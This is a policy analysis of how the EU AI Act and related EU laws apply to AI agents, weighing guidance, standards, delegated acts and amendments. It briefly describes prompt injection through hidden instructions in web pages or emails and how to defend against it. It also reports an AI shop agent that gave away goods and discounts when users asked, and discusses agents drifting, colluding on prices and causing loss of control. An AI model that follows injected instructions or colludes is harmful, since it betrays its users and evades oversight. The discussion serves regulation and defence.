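# Does the EU AI Act need new rules or high-risk listings for AI agents?

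## How the AI Act treats AI agents and how it could be changed

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages that run to August 2028. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for uses that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Some other systems, including chatbots, must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind many current products.

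An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions, with limited human involvement. An agent restocking an office, for example, might check the inventory, compare suppliers and place the order. The Act does not define AI agents, but the European Commission maintains that its existing definitions cover them. Some researchers, think tanks and members of the European Parliament agree that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it fails in practice. They want guidance, standards or high-risk listings written for agents.

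### Models and systems

The Act sets separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. A model becomes part of a system once somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The provider is the company that develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for private use.

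According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the AI Act Service Desk, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model and also count as an AI system, because it will usually have an interface. Agents are not a separate category, and the two definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission says only "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of artefact, and it calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary". The answer addresses whether the Act covers agents, but not how well its duties suit them.

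The AI Act's rules for AI systems ban harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, which the European Commission says may require developers to build safeguards into agents. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. Agents that qualify as high-risk will have to meet many more requirements. Under the Act's rules for models, autonomy and tool use can decide whether a model is designated as one with systemic risk. The provider of such a model must then assess and manage its risks, including those from its autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

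The split also affects who supervises an agent. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026 and made the AI Office, a department of the Commission, the exclusive supervisor of systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office therefore generally supervises agents that a model developer sells under its own name, with exceptions for regulated products and critical infrastructure, among others, while national authorities generally supervise agents that a start-up builds on another company's model.

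The same amendment added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a technical annex. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) lists codes that determine which technologies each body may handle when assessing certain high-risk systems before sale. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The codes do not define these technologies or make any system high-risk. Another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, so it is unclear which agents the last code is for.

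### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 offers two routes. One is for AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, where the product needs a third-party check before sale. Agents that work through software will more often meet the other route, Annex III. This is a closed list of use cases in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
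- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Software for sorting job applications is high-risk because its provider sells it for that use. Each listed area covers only particular uses. The insurance entry, for example, covers life and health insurance, so a system that prices car insurance works in a listed area but does not match a listed use.

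A system that matches a high-risk listing can still be exempt under Article 6(3), known as the filter. According to the official online text, the European Commission's *Article 6*, the system must pose no significant risk of harm and do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document that assessment, register the system and show the assessment to the authorities on request.

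A recruitment agent that only converts CVs into a standard format could probably use the filter, but not if it also ranks the candidates. Splitting an agent into small parts may not keep it out of the high-risk category. The law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's draft guidelines as exempting only genuinely separable components that do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern the data behind it, keep documentation and logs, enable human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties can also apply to a company that never set out to develop AI. If it repurposes a general office agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was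 not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Digital Omnibus kept this duty to cooperate and detailed what it includes, such as telling the new provider about known failure modes.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, and legislators moved it mainly because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. Systems already on the market by the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers update agents often, so whether the rules cover an existing agent may depend on what counts as a significant change.

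### The instruments for changing the rules

There are five ways to adapt this framework to agents. The table runs from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who decides | How binding | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission, with the member states' AI Board | Not binding | No fixed period; often months or more |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts draft it with industry and others; the Commission assesses it | Voluntary, with no presumption of compliance | About ten months for the first code |
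| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance | More than three years from request to first standard |
| Delegated act | The Commission; Parliament or Council can block it | Binding | Drafting time, then normally three to six months of scrutiny |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Binding | Eight months for the Digital Omnibus, over three years for the original Act |

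The Commission can issue guidelines without anyone else's consent, but its record of doing so quickly is mixed. Its guidelines on prohibited practices appeared in February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. Its guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026, and it was still preparing them in May. Guidelines cannot add a duty or a listing, but they can affect enforcement, because the amended Article 99 requires member states to take them into account when they lay down and implement penalties.

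The code of practice applies to models, so it can set out how the developer of a powerful model should test for risky autonomous behaviour, but it does not govern the company that turns the model into a purchasing or recruitment agent. In a recital in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Omnibus, the legislators describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". Providers may still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance.

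Harmonised standards give providers more, because authorities must presume that a provider following one complies with the requirements it covers. But the standards are severely delayed. The October 2026 update of *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission requested standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. A standard specific to agents would have to wait behind these, unless the drafters covered agents in the documents already under way.

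New legislation can change any part of the Act, including the definitions and the list of banned practices. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, which is fast for an EU law. But legislators faced an imminent deadline, and an amendment on agents would have no comparable one.

### What a delegated act could do

Article 7 lets the Commission add use cases to Annex III, or modify existing ones, without new legislation. Its wording, reproduced in *Article 7* by the compliance firm Holistic AI, has not changed since adoption. A new use case must meet two conditions.

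To be added to the high-risk list, AI systems must be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights equal to or greater than that of systems already listed. In its first annual review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission interprets the second condition as requiring a demonstrable risk similar to that of the listed systems, "not merely technological novelty or public concern". The Commission claims some discretion in weighing the evidence.

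Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for that comparison, and several seem to fit agents well. The Commission must consider "the extent to which the AI system acts autonomously", "the possibility for a human to override a decision" and whether the outcome "is easily corrigible or reversible". Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. An agent that acts before anyone has looked at its plan would look high-risk on all of these criteria. Others may weigh against listing agents, such as the benefits of the system and the protection that existing EU law already provides. The Commission must also consider evidence of past harm, which is harder to show for a technology with a short record of use.

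These criteria apply only within the eight areas, so the Commission cannot list an agent under Article 7 if its intended use lies elsewhere, however autonomous it is and however hard its mistakes are to undo. An agent that shops for a consumer, or one that writes and runs code on a company's servers, does not fall within an area merely because of what it can do. Tenant screening is a stronger candidate for listing. Respondents to a Commission consultation said that the essential-services entries do not clearly cover it, and the Commission is monitoring that area for gaps. If the evidence of risk were strong enough, the Commission could add tenant screening by delegated act, whether an agent or a simpler system does the work.

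A delegated act can thus list a use of agents as high-risk, but not agents as such. The Commission could perhaps include autonomy in the description of a use, for instance by listing systems that reject applicants without human approval. A general category for autonomous systems would not fit any existing area, and Parliament and Council would have to amend the Act to add one. Under *Article 112* of the Act, the Commission must review the use cases every year, but it need only report on the area headings by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. It may propose an amendment earlier if it finds one necessary.

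The Commission could also narrow the filter. Article 6(7) obliges it to delete any of the four conditions by delegated act if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that keeping the condition would weaken the Act's protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. If providers used the exemption for preparatory tasks to keep consequential agents out of the high-risk class, the Commission could remove that exemption, but this would affect every system that relies on it, not only agents.

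It is unclear whether the Commission can use its Article 7 power yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, part of an annotated edition of the Act, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for Annex III. The wording of the amended Article 113 appears to support that reading, because it defers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 7 is in Section 1. The legislators exempted only the classification guidelines under Article 6(5) from the delay, and could have exempted Article 7 too if they had wanted to.

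Three arguments support an earlier date. Article 97, which the Omnibus rewrote at the same time, gives the Commission the power for five years from 1 August 2024. The deferral applies "as regards AI systems classified as high-risk", a phrase that fits companies' duties better than a power of the Commission. The Commission also wrote in May 2026 that the rules could be revised before the high-risk provisions apply, although it wrote this before the Omnibus became law and did not mention Article 7 specifically.

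The later date is the safer reading, because Article 97 can set how long the Commission holds the power without determining when Article 7 begins to apply. The Commission can gather evidence and draft a delegated act in the meantime. But if it had to wait until 2 December 2027 to adopt the act, a new listing would normally enter into force between March and June 2028, after three to six months of scrutiny.

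## The case for guidance, standards or listings written for agents

The main argument for measures written for agents is that the Act's duties work badly when providers try to apply them to agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this a problem of "regulatory fit" rather than scope. In their view, lawmakers had in mind products with a settled function, which a company can test before sale and which then behave roughly as tested.

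The proposed remedies vary widely in strength. Most advocates want the AI Office to issue guidance and standards bodies to cover agents in the standards they are already writing. A few would consider adding agents to Annex III, and one group of academics proposes a rule that only the European Parliament and the Council could enact.

### Who answers for an agent

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, made an early version of the argument in *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet. The report examines what each company in the supply chain should do. In a talk on the report, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet describes an agent as a general-purpose model with scaffolding, the added software that lets a model use tools and act. Everyone in the chain has duties, but Staes-Polet places particular responsibility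 on model providers because they have the most expertise and resources.

A recruitment agent shows why the division matters. The model developer can train the model not to reveal sensitive data, which is more reliable than leaving every company that builds on the model to add its own safeguard. The system provider chooses the agent's tools, and the employer decides which inboxes and personnel files the agent can open. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the model developer cannot foresee risks that arise only from a particular set of tools in a particular workplace. They add that the employer has comparatively light duties, though it may have the most control over the agent in use. The makers of the tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on their contracts with the company that builds the agent.

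The Act does require companies to pass information down this chain. A model provider must give the companies that build on its model a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations, and the provider of a high-risk system must inform deployers. But a model provider could arguably meet its duty with a few general caveats. Guidance could specify how much detail is enough, for example whether the provider must report how often its model ignores limits on tool use, but it could not impose new duties on deployers or toolmakers.

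### Five requirements that fit agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues examine five problems: performance, misuse, oversight, privacy and equity. They focus on the agents that face the most requirements under the Act, those that are high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk. Most of the system requirements below do not apply to other agents.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both. Accuracy is a useful measure where there is a right answer, as when a tester checks an image classifier against labelled pictures. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. Consistency adds little, because testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Robustness fits agents better, but the article explains it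 mainly through backups and fail-safe plans, which help more when a component breaks than when an agent gradually starts to pursue its goal in a way that nobody intended.

The authors' main example is a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. The result depended heavily on who was using the agent, which is hard to test for before sale.

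Article 15 requires providers to declare the metrics they use but does not prescribe any. A standard could define suitable ones for agents, such as the share of tasks completed without exceeding a spending limit. Setting a pass mark is harder. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the relevant standard offers general metrics and methods but no threshold that a system must meet before it is sold, so two providers could follow it and sell agents of very different reliability. The lack of a threshold is a weakness for every kind of high-risk AI.

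Article 15 lists attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent then follows. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) go further in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, writing that only model providers must address misuse and that agent providers face just general cybersecurity requirements. This overstates the gap for high-risk agents, because Article 9 also requires their providers to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, as the longer paper acknowledges.

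The list in Article 15 is also not exhaustive. It comes after a general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's use or outputs, and prompt injection fits that description well. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, derive a concrete method from this duty. An agent that summarises emails needs permission to read them but not to send or delete them, so its provider should withhold those functions in the software interface instead of telling the model not to use them. An attacker may get the model to ignore an instruction, but the agent cannot use a function it does not have. A standard could require this without a change to the law, although an attacker can still make an agent do harm with permissions it legitimately holds.

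The argument about oversight is stronger. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand it, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement assumes that they can follow what the system is doing and that a safe state exists. But an agent may act faster than anyone can read, and stopping it does not undo a supplier payment or rejection letter it has already sent. Automatic shutdown has a related weakness, because someone must specify in advance what triggers it.

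Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as already fitting agents, because it requires oversight proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy. If a provider's risk assessment shows that an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk, the provider must therefore build in a check before the action, such as a confirmation prompt. On this reading, the stop button is one of several oversight tools, and complying may mean giving up some of the autonomy that makes agents useful. Gardhouse and colleagues identify a further gap that a technical standard would not close. Providers must design oversight measures and describe them to deployers, but deployers have no clear duty to implement complex ones. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and the Commission could issue guidance saying that this includes implementing the oversight measures in those instructions.

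Privacy is a weak reason to change the AI Act. The argument for change concerns Article 10, which regulates the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. Article 10 suits a finite dataset collected for a known purpose, but an agent keeps gathering data while it works and may carry it from one setting to another, for instance by passing a user's financial details to a clinic while booking an appointment. The Act leaves most of this to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose limits on the purpose and quantity of data use also apply while an agent is running. Privacy is still a good example of how guidance can help, as Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents under the GDPR in February 2026.

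The central provision on equity is Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. They must update the assessment when circumstances change, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that a periodic exercise can keep up with an agent whose behaviour shifts through use. Guidance could specify which changes in an agent call for an update. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that Article 27 leaves out many private deployers, including companies that use AI to manage staff. No standard can fix that, because the Act sets the scope. The gap is also not specific to agents, since a private employer with a simple CV-ranking program is equally exempt.

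### Agents that change after approval

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, usually without an outside assessor. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

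The idea comes from general EU product law. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide*, its non-binding handbook on that law, a software update turns a product into a new one if it meets three conditions. The update must change the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the risk assessment did not anticipate, and it must alter the hazard or raise the risk. Somebody must then supply the modified product or put it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test depends on an event, such as the release of an update. An agent can change without one, by accumulating memories across sessions or finding new ways to combine its tools.

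An agent's choice from a documented set of tools is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. Retraining the model on customers' data may be one if the original assessment did not cover it. Unplanned drift is harder to classify. An agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next, so without detailed records its provider cannot tell ordinary variation from a lasting change, or whether the assessment still holds. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot meet the Act's requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale, and so cannot lawfully go on the EU market. Under the postponed timetable, these requirements apply to Annex III systems only from December 2027, although Nannini and colleagues call them "already binding".

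This alone is not an argument for new rules. Product safety law is meant to keep a product off the market when its maker cannot show that it meets the requirements, and Nannini and colleagues propose a way to comply rather than an amendment. The provider would save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policy settings at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess it when the difference passes a threshold. Standards could set out this procedure in detail, but Nannini and colleagues also report that validated methods for evaluating agents, especially several working together, barely exist, which leaves standards bodies with little to write down.

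The unclear definition of substantial modification creates legal problems that a ban on untraceable agents would not solve. Providers usually assess their own systems, so a provider would decide whether its own system had been substantially modified, and it would have an interest in finding that it had not. Article 25 makes whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, but it may be unclear who that is when an agent drifts. If an agent changed because of what it remembered from one customer's work, the modifier could be that customer, the original provider or nobody. The transitional rule covers systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, and an agent could drift a long way without any change to its design. The Commission could address these problems in guidelines first. If it concluded that drift is never a change of design, only an amendment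 could bring those older agents under the Act.

### Agents from different providers

Harm can also arise from the way agents interact, even when each does what its provider intended. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren quotes the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The brief concentrates on agents from different companies, whose interactions nobody sees in full.

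There are precedents in simpler software. In the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in value, although no individual system malfunctioned. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing algorithms raised margins at drivers' expense. Nugteren's evidence from language models is less direct. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against under 3% for either alone. Because the study concerns a person who deliberately combines the models, it shows that testing models separately can miss a danger, but not that agents acting on their own will produce it.

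Article 15 already requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, and Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse such interactions after sale, where relevant. Nugteren objects that each provider can do this only from its own records. A provider cannot test its agent against every possible partner, and the Act has no mechanism for sharing findings. After a serious incident, the model provider reports to the AI Office and the system provider to a national authority, so each body may have only part of the information. Finding the cause is hard even with complete logs. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Today's models may do better, but a company with only part of the log would still be at a disadvantage.

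Most of Nugteren's recommendations could be carried out under the present Act. Standards could require verifiable identifiers, compatible logs, and tests in which an agent receives conflicting instructions or faces competitive pressure. The AI Office could coordinate investigations across companies. Nugteren also accepts that competition law may deal better with agents that collude on prices.

Standards work for high-risk agents because they can spell out a legal requirement that already applies. But if two purchasing agents that are not high-risk cause harm only in combination, the high-risk rules do not require either provider to look for that harm, and a better standard would not create such a duty. This gap is the starting point for proposals to widen the high-risk listings.

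### What each demand would change

Gardhouse and Oueslati want guidance from the AI Office mainly for providers of models with systemic risk, whose duties already apply. They ask how far such a provider must anticipate that others will build agents on its model, what adequate protection against loss of control looks like for an agent, and who should deal with risks that arise only between agents. System providers face uncertainty too. In an example from Gardhouse and colleagues, an agent that trains a company's own staff may or may not fall under the Annex III entry for vocational training institutions.

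The Commission has since met part of this demand. Two weeks after Gardhouse and Oueslati published their article on 5 May 2026, it released draft guidelines on high-risk classification. Nugteren reports that these treat an agentic system as a single system if its linked actions serve one high-risk purpose. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the guidelines also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, and a bare disclaimer is not enough. Under separate draft guidelines on transparency, an agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to deal with a person. The drafts concern systems, however, and do not settle the questions about models.

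Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the Commission to make sure the committee drafting the standards covers agents explicitly, starting with human oversight, data that an agent collects while running, and the meaning of accuracy in open-ended tasks. *Ahead of the Curve* had predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful. They report that the draft on risk management takes a system's autonomy into account, and they expect the drafts on oversight and cybersecurity to deal with agents that use tools. But most of the texts were confidential in early 2026, so they partly inferred the contents from what the Act requires. They also say the cybersecurity draft predates a widely used list of threats to agents, published by the security organisation OWASP in December 2025. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026,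 so material on agents could still be added, though this could delay them further.

No organisation appears to have asked outright for an agent listing in Annex III. Nugteren, writing in a personal capacity, comes closest, recommending that the Commission "consider" adding agents above certain thresholds of autonomy or capability. Nugteren would look at whether an agent can start actions unprompted and how sensitive its tools are, since an agent that can only query a search engine differs greatly from one with access to bank accounts. The brief also cites *Ahead of the Curve*, a 2026 article by Gardhouse and Oueslati, for the view that agents may warrant an update of Annex III, but the article does not ask for one. The European Commission's 2025 consultation showed little sign of public demand either. About 20% of the 547 respondents proposed new use cases or areas or raised the question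 of adding them, and agents are not among the recurring concerns that the Commission lists. However, the consultation closed in July 2025, before many of the agent failures that advocates now cite.

Nugteren's proposal also has a legal problem, because a delegated act cannot go beyond the eight existing high-risk areas. The brief presents a delegated act as the way to reach risks that depend on an agent's autonomy rather than on a particular use, but such an act could not cover two ordinary purchasing agents that cause harm only in combination.

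Covering those agents would require dedicated rules. In 2025, Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo of the University of Bologna proposed a "Risk Jump" rule that would automatically classify a highly autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its field. This would close the gap left by standards and guidance, but it would require amending the Act, and legislators would have to define a level of autonomy that providers and authorities could measure. Gardhouse and colleagues do not ask for such a rule. They argue that drafting rules cannot by itself solve the problem of monitoring agents in use, and that regulators need more technical staff. In late 2025, the AI Office had about 125 employees for all its tasks, while the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 for implementing the Act alone.

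## The case that the existing rules suffice or already ask too much

There are two separate arguments against new measures for agents. One is that EU law already covers agents well enough, and the other is that the AI Act already costs companies too much for the EU to add to it. Someone can accept either argument without the other. For example, a regulator could think the law sufficient and its cost reasonable, while a start-up could find the Act badly suited to its agent and still want no more rules.

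### Regulating uses instead of technologies

The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so an agent that ranks job applicants will be high-risk for the same reason as a simple scoring program. A separate category for agents would add little protection for those applicants, and it could cover low-risk agents, such as one that reorders printer paper.

Providers cannot escape the rules just by describing a consequential agent as preparatory. According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states' officials, authorities can override a provider's claim to the filter and fine a provider that used it to get around the rules. Anyone who suspects such evasion can complain.

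The British government applies the same principle. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) says the UK wants to regulate most AI at the point of use, "including agentic AI tools". Britain had no general AI law at the time, so the answer supports the principle but not the EU's list of uses.

A category for agents would also need a definition. The European Commission calls the line between agents and other AI "blurry and still evolving". In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Busch (2026) points out that a leading textbook's definition of an agent would include a thermostat. A definition based on autonomy would exclude the thermostat, but a provider might avoid being covered by adding a confirmation button that users press without reading what they are confirming. A definition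 based on today's designs could be out of date before it took effect.

The EU has not always kept to this principle. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers added the separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. A model with so many possible uses does not fit a list of uses, and neither do some agents. An office agent might schedule meetings one day and screen job applicants the next. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents with serious effects could fall outside the Act's core duties because it is hard to determine their use in advance.

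Defenders of the present law can also point to the rules for models. Under the code of practice, developers of the most powerful models must test them with tools and scaffolding and always assess the risk of losing control of them. The code also lists collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. It deals with agents without a new legal category, although these commitments cover only models with systemic risk.

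### The Commission's answers to Parliament

In September 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents and whether it planned a strategy for them. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*, an article for the news service MLex, that Lagodinsky cited risks from autonomous operation, interactions between systems and misuse, and pointed to rapid launches by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

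Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied with "preliminary observations". According to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025), her reply raised doubts about whether agents always count as AI systems. Lagodinsky warned that the Act's definition may not capture the actions agents take on their own. The Commission planned to monitor developments and did not rule out further action.

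Lagodinsky's doubt about the definition looks weak. Article 3(1) covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and its list of outputs is open-ended. An agent's payment instruction is an output that influences a virtual environment, so the definition does not need to list actions separately.

Virkkunen has also said that the Act covers agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, and that its transparency requirements apply too, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. A general-purpose AI system uses a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. This classification adds few duties of its own, so an agent that is not high-risk mainly faces the Act's bans and transparency rules. A shopping agent that spends twice its owner's budget may violate neither. For everyday agents like this one, the argument that the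 existing rules suffice depends on other EU laws.

### Other EU laws that apply to agents

Law firms describe the reach of those laws differently. Steptoe's *AI Agents* calls agents "already subject to extensive regulation under EU law". Hogan Lovells finds that the EU's digital rules capture them "only in part", and notes that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, has no clear category for them. An example from each of four areas of law shows how much they cover:

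- **Data protection:** If a bank's agent rejects a loan application with no human involvement, the GDPR generally lets the applicant contest the decision and ask for a person to step in.
- **Consumer protection:** Companies that let people search for products from different sellers must disclose the main factors behind the ranking. Busch expects this to extend to agents' recommendations, so the provider of a travel agent would probably have to explain why one hotel comes above another.
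- **Cybersecurity:** Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in digital products that attackers are actively exploiting, as Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, explains. This would probably cover an agent sold as installable software, but not every agent that runs purely as an online service.
- **Product liability:** The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective agent deletes a consumer's family photos, the manufacturer may owe compensation even if it was not at fault.

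None of these examples clearly helps the owner of the overspending shopping agent. The Product Liability Directive, for instance, does not cover purely financial loss. Busch concludes that EU consumer law is not ready for agents, because it assumes that a human makes each purchase, usually on a screen. The Consumer Rights Directive requires consumers to "explicitly acknowledge" that they must pay, typically by pressing a button, and it is unclear whether an agent can do this for them. Agents that trade directly through software interfaces bypass both the button and the information displayed around it.

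Busch also finds that the law protects people from manipulative web design but does not protect the agents that act for them. A dishonest seller could change how an agent classifies a product by altering its image in a way no human would notice. If an agent buys the wrong product or exceeds its spending limit, consumer law offers little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the seller should bear the loss.

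Busch recommends gradual reform. The Commission would start by updating its guidance on existing consumer law. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law proposal then due in the third quarter of 2026, would settle the most urgent questions, including whether contracts made by agents are valid. Later rules could build consumer protection into the technical protocols that agents use to trade, once it is clear which ones will prevail. Busch also suggests lighter rules where the consumer approves each purchase, and possibly requiring the consumer to confirm purchases above a certain value where the agent otherwise buys alone.

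Busch thinks acting too late is now a greater risk than acting too early, because the EU regulated online platforms only after their markets had consolidated. Busch's paper is part of a CERRE series that received support or input from companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are Busch's own.

This is good evidence that EU law as a whole is insufficient, but it does not support listing agents in Annex III. Classifying a shopping agent as high-risk would not determine whether its purchases are valid or who pays for its mistakes.

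### The Digital Omnibus and the cost of the Act

The argument that the AI Act is too burdensome has already changed the law. On 7 November 2025, a European Commission spokesperson said that the Commission was hearing concerns about the Act from industry and member states, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). Twelve days later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, arguing in its explanatory memorandum that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. The European Parliament and Council agreed, calling the compliance burden "heavier than expected" in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

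The Omnibus did more than postpone the high-risk rules:

- It extended relief for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category.
- It softened the duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. They must now take measures to support this.
- It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems meant only for purposes such as automation, convenience or user assistance.
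- It allowed more companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.
- It let the Commission limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection.
- It banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The narrower definition of a safety component could matter for agents inside regulated products. An agent that books a machine's routine servicing for convenience is not high-risk merely because it runs inside the machine. The new ban is a useful precedent for those who argue that the existing rules suffice, because legislators responded to a new technology by prohibiting a harmful practice rather than a type of model. But it also shows that they will amend the Act when they think its rules leave a serious harm unaddressed.

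The legislators granted less relief than the Commission proposed. The Commission wanted to remove companies' AI literacy duty and end the registration of systems that use the filter. The final law kept registration and a weaker literacy duty.

The Commission estimated that its AI proposal would save companies, authorities and the public between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. It also expected the AI Office to need 53 full-time staff for its new supervisory work, compared with 117 across the member states if national authorities kept the task. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the whole digital package, which also covers data and cybersecurity, would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029.

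These figures are weak evidence about agents. They estimate the effect of the proposal, which differs from the final law, and they cover AI of every kind. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no meaningful options to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that several amendments could increase legal uncertainty. Even if the estimates are right, they measure savings from easing existing duties, not the cost of an agent listing.

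Industry complaints about the Act need similar care. In June 2026, the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small software developers, responded to the European Commission's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). ACT wants classification to follow a system's stated purpose, not the "hypothetical or theoretical capabilities" of the model underneath. It also asks for:

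- Annex III entries that cover only systems that make or materially influence the decision in question
- a simple template for small companies that use the filter
- confirmation that ordinary configuration or fine-tuning does not turn a customer into a provider.

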